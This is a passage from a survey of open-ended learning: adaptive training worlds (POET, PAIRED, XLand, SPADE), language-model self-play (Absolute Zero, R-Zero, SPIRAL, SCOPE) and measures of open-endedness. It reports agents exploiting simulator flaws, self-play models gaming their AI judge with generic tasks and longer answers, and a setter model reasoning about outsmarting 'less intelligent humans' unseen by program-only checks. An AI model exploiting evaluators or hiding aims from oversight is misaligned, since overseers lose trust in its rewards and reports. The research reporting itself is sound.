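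Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the arena. With the same computing power, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence, which agrees with *AutoDIME*'s explanation that useful accidents are rarer in larger arenas. The report by Mei and colleagues stops at ramp defence, so it does not show whether box surfing would appear again.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, tried a much smaller version with flying agents. They report that hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original, but OpenAI's 25 million were games of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps in all. Kamal and colleagues also rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty. Their experiment shows that designers can teach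 fort-building quickly if they know in advance that they want it, but it provides little evidence about whether competition would have produced it. Without the graded levels, the hiders learned only to run away, but the team ended that comparison after 3.3 million steps, equal to fewer than 14,000 of OpenAI's games.

*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained AI model. One hider arranges the scene before one seeker takes its turn. Both see generated images of the arena and act by writing short computer programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviews its own attempts and records what it learned in a "playbook" that it can consult later. The hiders used panels to build a shelter by the fourth round, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth, within 50 games.

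OpenAI's seekers needed about 100 million games, but the *AgentGarten* report warns against using the two figures to compare efficiency. OpenAI's agents began with random networks and had to discover by accident that a ramp could get them over a wall. A pretrained model starts with knowledge of what ramps are for, but has to work out how to move one into position. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

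The new experiment also doesn't show how much the rivalry contributed. The same routine of practice and written notes improved results in four other simulated worlds where the agents had no opponent. In one, two cars had to swap ends of a single-lane bridge, and the time they took fell from 71 seconds to 41 over four rounds. Each world had only one attempt per round, so some of the improvement could be luck. Researchers could isolate the effect of competition in hide-and-seek by comparing a seeker that practises against hiders that never change with one whose opponents also learn.

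## Training worlds that adapt to the agent

Hide-and-seek probably ran out of strategies because hiders and seekers could do only a limited number of things in its arena. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had argued earlier that year that any fixed task has such a limit. They wrote that no amount of coevolution at Go will produce an intelligence that can write poetry or invent mathematics, and concluded that the environment must change along with the agents.

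### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers, each on its own obstacle course. It starts with one untrained walker on flat ground. As training continues, it creates new courses by randomly altering old ones and tries out walkers on one another's courses. A new course may have wider gaps, taller stumps, higher steps or rougher ground.

A walker must reach the end and score at least 230 to solve a course. A course can produce offspring once its walker scores 200, and POET keeps a new course only if the walker that starts on it scores between 50 and 300. This filter removes courses that look much too hard or too easy for the current walkers. POET keeps up to 20 courses active at once and removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

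Moving walkers between courses can help one that has stopped improving. In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it stumbled at first but eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved this walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

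Wang and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could solve courses that POET had produced. Walkers trained from scratch on three of these courses never scored above 40, usually because they stopped in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Training on a series of steadily harder courses leading straight to the target often worked for the easier targets but not for the harder ones. This comparison favours POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. When the team turned off transfers between courses, POET itself solved no courses in the hardest category. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

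POET's courses adjust to the walkers but do not compete with them. The courses change at random, and the filter rejects a new course if its first walker does very badly. Difficulty rises because the walkers outgrow the easier courses.

### Regret and impossible mazes

A designer that looks for an agent's weaknesses might find useful challenges faster than random changes do. But if the designer is rewarded when the agent fails, it can simply make the task impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) proposed rewarding it instead for regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the agent's actual score.

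Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly invented maze, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The designer builds a maze $\theta$, and both the agent in training (the protagonist, $P$) and the second agent (the antagonist, $A$) try to solve it. If $U_\theta$ is an agent's score in that maze, the estimated regret is

$$R(\theta) = U_\theta(A) - U_\theta(P).$$

Training rewards the designer and the antagonist for high regret, and the protagonist for low regret. Suppose an agent scores up to 1 for reaching the goal, less the longer it takes, and 0 if it never gets there.

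| Maze | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Designer's reward for failure | Designer's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for failure does equally well with any of the last three mazes. But once the protagonist learns to solve the short maze, that maze earns the designer −0.8, while the maze with the walled-in goal always earns 0. So the designer will tend to settle on impossible mazes, which teach the protagonist nothing. A designer rewarded for regret does best with the short maze, the easiest one that only the antagonist can solve. When the protagonist learns to solve it, the regret there falls to 0 and the long maze becomes the best choice.

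PAIRED involves real rivalry, because the designer and antagonist gain when the protagonist does worse than it could. The protagonist's skill also transferred to mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's agents solved a difficult labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and another large maze in 18 per cent. Agents whose designer was rewarded when they failed solved the labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved the other maze. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

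The antagonist's ability limits what the designer can learn to build. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, the estimated regret is zero, just as for an impossible maze. The estimate can also be too high, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If each agent solves a maze half the time, the estimated regret is therefore positive even though the agents are equally good.

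Dennis and colleagues describe POET as a method that rewards failure, and report that a simplified substitute for it did about as well as random layouts. This result is weak evidence about POET itself, because the substitute lacked POET's filter, which rejects courses on which walkers do very badly.

### DeepMind's XLand and AdA

DeepMind applied filtering to a much larger range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulator that generates three-dimensional worlds and games for one to three players. Each player has a goal made from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay out of sight. A player earns a point for each time step its goal is met, up to 900 points.

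Before using a task for training, the system had the agent and a player making random moves each try it ten times. It kept the task if the random player did badly, the agent reliably did better, and the agent rarely scored very high. The thresholds changed during training. The team trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

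The final agent scored at least one point in 95 per cent of the test tasks, none of which had appeared in training. The team found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for a human. One point in a two-minute game is a low standard, but the agent also averaged 585 points on 42 human-written tasks, at least 65 per cent of what a perfect player could get. On some new tasks, about 30 minutes of further training produced large gains, whereas training from scratch often failed completely. In hide-and-seek, which it had never practised, the agent followed its opponent closely as a seeker and moved away behind a ramp as a hider. This behaviour resembles the chasing phase of OpenAI's experiment more than the later fort-building phases.

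The filter only adjusted difficulty, but many of the games were competitive, and the opponents included the best agents from earlier generations. As the agents improved, the filter selected more competitive games and stronger opponents, although nobody had programmed it to. Stooke and colleagues also found that the agents learned much less from unfiltered tasks.

Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent that had to work out the rules of each new world. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules were hidden, so AdA had to experiment. It got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones.

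The new version of XLand allowed more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and DeepMind generated a pool of 25 billion of them. One selection method kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, and agents trained this way did much better than agents given random tasks. AdA improved with repeated attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. It also improved about as quickly as human players on 30 tasks that people had written, though the humans had to deal with a lag in the controls.

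AdA's tasks were either single-player or fully cooperative, so its ability to adapt did not depend on rivalry. A large, varied set of tasks matched to the agent's ability was enough.

### Environments written as programs

XLand's designers had to decide in advance what kinds of goals and rules a task could contain. A language model that writes code has much more freedom in designing tasks. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write environments as Python programs and to solve them. Other systems have language models set themselves questions, but SPADE's environments can respond to a series of actions. In one type, the model uses simulated software tools to look up and update records.

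When the model designs an environment, it also writes a hint that gives the key idea without the answer. SPADE estimates regret as the model's average score with the hint minus its average without it, so it needs no separate antagonist. In one audio task, the model averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, for a regret of 0.35. An impossible environment should have no regret, because the hint doesn't help.

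Regret makes up only 40 per cent of the designer's reward. The other 60 per cent depends on difficulty, and is highest when the model wins between 40 and 60 per cent of the time without the hint. The rivalry is therefore weaker than in PAIRED. The same network also plays both roles, so what it learns as designer changes how it plays.

Liu and colleagues tested SPADE on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, none of which it used for training. These are the average scores for the largest model they trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, after training on games.

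| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written by the original model | 51.4 |
| RLVE, a set engineered by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without a memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without source documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without designer training or memory | 40.5 |

RLVE already adjusts the difficulty of its 400 kinds of environment, so SPADE's lead over it suggests that new kinds help. But about four-fifths of SPADE's gain over the original model came from four puzzle benchmarks, the ones most like its training games. Competition mathematics improved by only about one point. SPADE's lead over RLVE was also much larger for this model than for two smaller ones (5.3 points against 1.6 and 1.7), partly because RLVE made the large model worse on four of the eight benchmarks.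 SPADE's score comes from the saved version of the model that did best on these benchmarks, so it may be slightly inflated.

Training on tool-use environments raised the same model's score from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent and from 49.0 to 54.7 on a test of function calling over several turns. Liu and colleagues compared these scores only with the original model's and with those reported in other teams' papers, so the comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from adapting the environments.

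The variety of SPADE's environments depended heavily on human writing. For each new set, the designer received passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, such as web pages and science textbooks. Without these passages, it once produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The environments were about as varied as in the full system when the designer had the documents but no training or memory. Training the designer mainly made the environments more suitable for learning. For example, the share of physics environments that revealed the relevant formula at the start fell from 25 to 5 per cent.

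### Generated interactive worlds

Some newer systems train agents inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside such a model and selected generated worlds that suited the agents' current ability. The agents then did well in environments they had not seen, although the world model had learned from a narrower set of recordings.

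Google's Genie 3 generates photorealistic worlds that an agent can explore. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that an agent trained in video games and research simulators could find its way to landmarks in these worlds, but it gives only unscored demonstrations. The paper has better evidence of learning in ASKA, a commercial game that the agent had not trained on. Google's Gemini model scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the results. Over successive rounds, the agent's scores across a fixed set of tasks rose past 50, the threshold for success. Gemini can also generate tasks that target the agent's weaknesses.

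Most systems that generate worlds for simulated robots still don't adapt to the agent's performance, according to *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026). In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), however, a coding agent builds new scenes based on how the learner performs. The paper reports better results than training in fixed environments. Here too, the generator acts as a teacher. *COvolve* (2026) is closer to an arms race because it treats writing environments and writing policies as a two-player zero-sum game.

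### What still limits adaptive worlds

The language for describing tasks sets one limit. POET can vary only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size, so Wang and colleagues expected that it could eventually "max out" the difficulty. Human players could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA failed it because such situations were extremely rare in XLand. Python can describe any environment a computer can run, but SPADE's designer is limited to programs its underlying model can write.

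The physics of a simulated world also affects what agents can learn. POET's walkers have fixed bodies, so some gaps will always be too wide for them to jump. World models can also predict things that would never happen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that agents can learn to exploit such errors, much as OpenAI's seekers exploited a flaw in their simulator to ride on boxes. For example, an agent might learn to pass through a wall that the model fails to keep solid, which is a skill it can't use elsewhere.

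Endless tasks are of little use if they are trivial or repetitive, so something has to select the ones worth learning. POET favours courses that differ from earlier ones, but a new combination of gaps and stumps may teach nothing new. OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system that also writes environments as code, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. That model is not trained during the process, so its criteria stay the same while the agent improves. SPADE has no such judge, but people chose the six skill categories its games cover. With only two categories, the average score fell from 58.3 to 53.7.

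Computing power limits all of these systems. A single POET run, which trained walkers in a two-dimensional world, took about ten days on 256 processor cores. AdA's main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, equal to more than a century of continuous play. Testing whether tasks are suitable takes further computation, and XLand needed up to 20 trial games for each candidate. For games, SPADE plays each environment 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it, so measuring regret requires a quarter more play.

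## Language models that set their own problems

SPADE's language model writes whole environments, but most systems of this kind write single problems. One copy of a model, the setter, invents a problem, and another copy, the solver, tries to answer it. The setter usually gets the most reward for problems the solver answers only some of the time, so it has to find harder ones as the solver improves. The two are only partly rivals, because the setter gets no reward if the solver always fails. The main difficulty is knowing which answers are right, because a newly invented problem has no answer key, whereas the rules of the game determine who wins when AlphaZero plays itself.

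### Python as the judge

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden from the solver. For example, a program that adds the two smallest numbers in a list gives 4 for the list 5, 1, 3. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the list and has to predict the 4. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the 4, and any list that gives 4 is correct. In an induction task, it sees a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

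For the first two kinds of task, the setter looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and input. Python runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise, the result becomes the correct answer. The solver then makes several attempts, Python checks them, and training updates the single network that plays both roles. The process started from one program that returned its input unchanged.

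The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If $\bar r$ is the share of its attempts that succeed, the setter earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The setter's reward is 0 for a problem that the solver never solves, 0.75 for one that it solves a quarter of the time, and 0 for one that it always solves. The reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favours problems of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the setter gets 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times. The reward for very hard problems therefore depends heavily on luck. If the solver has a 5 per cent chance on each attempt, it will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, and the setter will get nothing.

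### What Absolute Zero gained

The team's best-known result is for a 7-billion-parameter programming model, whose average score on standard programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of this size in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Models trained on human-curated programming problems improved in mathematics by an average of 0.65 points.

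Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which belongs to a different model family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-curated problems.

Rewarding the setter contributed little to these results. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 when the setter was rewarded and to 45.4 when it wasn't, so about four-fifths of the gain remained without the reward. The setter still changed in both versions because it shared a network with the solver. Hiding earlier tasks from the setter lowered the final score more, to 43.8. Variety in the tasks seems to have mattered more than having a setter that was learning to challenge the solver.

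Zhao and colleagues also reported several instances of reasoning that worried them. In one, at step 132 of training, the Llama model was acting as setter and planning a deliberately convoluted function. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The team called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that systems like theirs still need oversight. The instructions partly explain the passage, since they called for a puzzle that would be hard for a "test subject" and described it as an I.Q. test. The passage is weak evidence that the model had any lasting aim. But the automatic checks could not have caught a worse case, because they examine only the program, not the reasoning behind it.

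### Games instead of problems

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through real contests. Each model played both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. It reasoned in words before each move, and the winner earned 1 and the loser −1. The training contained no mathematics problems. The team then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, and compared self-play with imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model.

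| Model | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play, while the two models with further training gained less than 2.5. For the smallest model, imitation alone produced more than half the gain, and self-play at poker alone raised the score to 43.4.

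Poker might help with mathematics by teaching general habits of reasoning. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in the trained model's games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, as fewer mathematics problems call for it. These results fit transfer from poker to mathematics, but the habits could also have become more common because the model was reasoning more carefully in general.

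The team also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues attribute self-play's larger gains to an opponent that keeps improving. They note that the self-play model won 50 to 53 per cent of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, at every stage they checked. A near-even win rate can occur whether or not the model is improving, so the reasoning scores are better evidence of improvement.

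Self-play also had its own failure, which the team calls "thinking collapse". In one version, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its reasoning score fell from 44 to 40 per cent. The rewards were too noisy, partly because some roles are easier to win from. The team fixed this by subtracting the average result for each game and role from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

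### Two models and a majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made the setter and solver separate models that start as identical copies. The setter writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so Python cannot check the answers. Instead, the solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the setter earns

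$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed.

The vote works if the solver's mistakes are scattered. If five answers to a question are right and the others all differ from one another, the vote picks the right answer and training makes it more likely. But if three answers to another question are right and five share the same mistake, training reinforces the mistake, and this question would pass the filter too.

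After three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters had improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics tests, and from 26.3 to 31.2 on tests of general reasoning. The size of the mathematics gain is uncertain. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, used the same model and mathematics tests but measured 46.2 before training and 49.1 for R-Zero's best result, a gain of 2.9 points instead of about 7. The two teams' scores for the trained model are close, so most of the difference comes from their scores for the untrained model.

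The gains also didn't last. Huang and colleagues found that models of every size they tried eventually got worse, although larger ones declined later. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. When Li and colleagues continued training the 4-billion-parameter model for ten rounds, its final score was 11.6 points lower than before any training.

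### How the questions deteriorate

Li and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check samples of the questions. In the first round, 76.5 per cent were valid, but by the fifth only 39.5 per cent were. The rest had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. The filter that Huang and colleagues had expected to remove bad questions made the problem worse. Only 27.6 per cent of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid, probably because faulty questions often produce the partial disagreement that the filter selects for.

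To test whether the faults did any harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version included 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired for the other version. The model scored 46.5 after training on the original set and 49.9 after training on the repaired one, so faulty questions explain at least part of the decline.

The setter had also begun to repeat itself. Three types of question made up 59.5 per cent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty for repetition is based on wording, so the setter could avoid much of the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. The system sorted questions of the most common type into 22 separate groups.

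Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that the variety of R-Zero's questions dropped sharply in the first 50 training steps, after which the questions became extremely long. Their system, R-Few, prevents this by using between 1 and 5 per cent of a collection of 232,000 human questions. On nine tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 with R-Zero and 50.7 with R-Few at 5 per cent. It averaged 51.4 with SPICE, a system that takes its questions and answers from documents, and 54.3 after training on the full human collection. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged slightly more with R-Few (56.7) than with the full collection (56.0).

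Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and rewards the setter only for valid questions of a new type. After ten rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model reached its highest score so far, 5.75 points above where it started. But it had first learned to recognise invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled, so the system did not improve entirely by itself.

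### Correct answers to useless problems

Reliable checking removes one cause of collapse, but the setter can still produce problems from which the solver learns nothing. Bailey, Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem still unproved, a setter wrote an easier, related one for practice.

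When the setter's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its theorems became long and convoluted. Eventually, more than 80 per cent had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". They were difficult enough to earn a reward, and Lean checked every proof correctly, but practising on them did not help the solver prove the target theorems. Freezing the setter didn't work either, because the solver soon learned all it could from the setter's problems.

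The team therefore added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each practice theorem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The setter's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score. If the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, the difficulty score is normally 0.75. A Guide score of 0.9 then gives a reward of about 0.68, and a Guide score of 0.2 gives 0.15.

With the Guide, the solver kept improving for 200 rounds. Within 80 rounds it had proved more theorems than the projected limit of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method the team tried. Bailey and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that the solver's own limit is 7 per cent higher than that one. The solver also proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But the solver, which is smaller, had trained on these theorems and made about 1,600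 attempts at each, so it is not necessarily the better prover in general.

Despite the name "self-guidance", people helped shape the Guide. During a long test run, the researchers repeatedly read the setter's problems, found flaws and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise them.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker judges the results and weakest where a model judges its own. It attributes collapse to weak checking, but the Lean experiment shows that the problems also need filtering. Without both safeguards, long runs appear to collapse by default.

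### A small model with a growing set of problems

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) reports a simpler system that improved over three rounds. A 4-billion-parameter model writes short Lua programs and predicts each one's output four times. If any prediction is wrong, the program and its actual output join a collection. After each round, the original model trains afresh on the whole collection, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.

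On a new exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3 per cent to 8.7 after the first round, then to 13.8 and finally 16.7. Schröder's earlier exam was made up of programs that the original model had got wrong, and on it even the first round seemed to bring a large gain. The new exam showed that most of that gain came from how he had chosen the questions.

Successive rounds may not have been necessary. When the original model wrote all the problems and trained once on 2,100 of them, it reached 14.6 per cent. The 2.1-point difference between this and the result from successive rounds is too small to be conclusive. The experiment therefore shows that more problems with reliable answers help, but not that having an improved model write them helps. The same approach produced no gain on tasks involving whole software projects, or for an agent with 27 billion parameters.

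### Tasks without a correct answer

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to tasks that can't be graded by running code, such as writing an essay, by giving the setter and the judge information that the solver lacks. The setter reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a summary, a plan or a question that needs a long answer. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same article and lists criteria for a good response. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. The judge then marks each criterion as met or not. The setter's reward is highest when the solver's responses meet half the criteria on average.

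Kwan and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds and compared them with the same models trained on about 9,000 curated tasks.

| Model | Before training | Curated tasks | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

These are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, which a different AI model scored. SCOPE also raised scores on short factual questions by 7.8 to 13.8 points, although its training included no such questions. An adapting setter mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. When the setter was frozen, the solver stopped improving after the first round.

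The setter and the solver both exploited the judge. The setter wrote generic tasks when there was no check that they were relevant to the article. The solver wrote longer and longer answers when there was no penalty for length, because the judge tended to prefer them. The criteria were the main weakness, since Kwan and colleagues found that the model was better at applying criteria than at writing good ones. Three rounds are also too few to rule out a later collapse, because R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before it declined.

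Such work is still uncommon. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that most studies focus on tasks with checkable answers. They also tested how easily length, formatting and tone mislead AI judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better of two answers 36 per cent of the time without explicit criteria and 75 per cent with them.

### New ability or existing skill

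Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models begin self-play having learned from a large amount of human writing, including mathematics textbooks and worked solutions. Self-play may therefore teach them something new, or make them better at using what they already know.

Much of the gain on mathematics tests seems to come from models using their existing skills better. SPIRAL's games of noughts and crosses, simplified poker and negotiation seem unlikely to teach a model the content of competition mathematics, but they could teach it to reason carefully before answering. This would also explain why SPIRAL's gains were so small for the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning. Absolute Zero's gains also depended on the original model, with the larger Qwen models improving most and Llama much less. R-Zero's majority vote supplies no outside information, so it mainly teaches the solver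 to be more consistent in giving the answers it already favours.

Pretraining also influences which problems a model sets. When Yu, Mou and colleagues asked several models to write questions without any examples, each model's questions covered a different range of subjects. The effective number of distinct kinds of question was 12.0 and 11.1 for the two models with the most varied questions. Drawing on a whole set of human-written questions raised it to 29.1.

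The Lean experiment is the strongest evidence of new ability. Its solver eventually proved theorems that it had failed to prove in earlier rounds. It also outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and repeated attempts without training, which suggests that the original model needed more than extra tries. Schröder's model also received new information, because Lua supplied the correct output when the model predicted a program's output wrongly. Even in these cases, the models relied on pretraining to write meaningful theorems and programs.

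### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This differs from self-play because people can supply the problems. Tencent's AI laboratory took part in the research on R-Zero and R-Few, so large companies are studying self-play. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. This shows that AI helps build AI, but not that Claude sets its own training problems.

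These disclosures don't show whether the leading laboratories' strongest models train on problems they set themselves, how much of their ability comes from such training, or whether long runs collapse. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can see industrial practice only through what companies choose to publish, which reveals least about the most advanced systems. The published experiments are a poor guide to those systems because most used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models gained more from Absolute Zero, and R-Zero's larger models took longer to decline. If those trends hold at larger sizes, self-play could work considerably better in the laboratories' own models, but Schröder's failure to improve a 27-billion-parameter agent is a reason for caution.

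## How open-endedness is defined and measured

Calling an arms race open-ended is a prediction that it would keep producing something new, so a test has to specify what counts as new and what a run of limited length can show about the future. R-Zero's solver improved for three rounds and then declined. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents showed no new strategy for 270 million games and then began to ride on boxes. Anyone who had stopped watching a little earlier would have misjudged both.

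Win rates can't settle this, because rivals who improve together stay level. Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results, have other weaknesses. A player rated $R_A$ should on average score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

against one rated $R_B$, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Suppose three strategies beat one another in a ring at that rate. A team that rates each new champion only by its games against the last one will add 100 points each time. After three changes it is back at the original strategy, which now has 300 more points than before. Rating all three together avoids this mistake but still measures only strength. A chess program gains rating points when it runs on a faster computer, although its method is the same.

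Researchers have no agreed definition of open-ended evolution, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes. Channon reports in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* that a workshop came close to agreeing on a loose one, under which a system is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of organisms and never reaches a state where nothing fundamentally new appears. Some researchers also require the most complex organisms to become more complex over time.

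### Counting what lasts

The first quantitative test came from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. They reasoned that a useful innovation will persist. The researcher first chooses the "components" to follow, such as genes, genotypes or species. Each component has a counter that rises by one at every time step in which the component exists. Let $a_i(t)$ be the count for component $i$, or zero if it is absent at time $t$, and let $D(t)$ be the number of components present. Total activity, mean activity and new activity are then

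$$A_{\text{cum}} = \sum_i a_i, \qquad \bar A_{\text{cum}} = \frac{A_{\text{cum}}}{D}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{a_0 \le a_i \le a_1} a_i.$$

The limits $a_0$ and $a_1$ pick out components that have lasted long enough to be probably useful but are still fairly recent.

Take four genes, with limits of 2 and 4. The last column of the table assumes that nothing evolves for another 100 steps.

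| | Steps present | Activity at step 6 | Activity at step 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene W | From 1 | 6 | 106 |
| Gene X | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene Y | From 4 | 3 | 103 |
| Gene Z | From 6 | 1 | 101 |
| Total activity | | 10 | 310 |
| Mean activity | | 3.3 | 103.3 |
| New activity | | 1 | 0 |

Total activity has grown 31-fold even though evolution has stopped. A system is therefore unbounded only if its total activity grows without limit and its new activity stays positive.

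Useless genes can also persist by luck. To correct for this in simulations, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" alongside the real population. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen one reproduces or dies in the shadow. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity kept growing and new families kept appearing, so they classed the biosphere as unbounded. They used no shadow because they thought a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving fossils. The growth in diversity may be partly an artefact, since recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones.

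No simulation they tested did as well. In Echo, where agents fight, trade and mate, diversity always levelled off. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation of self-copying programs that compete for computer memory, also fell short. Tierra is famous for an arms race in which some programs became parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions, and the neighbours evolved resistance. That arms race was not enough to make Tierra open-ended by this measure.

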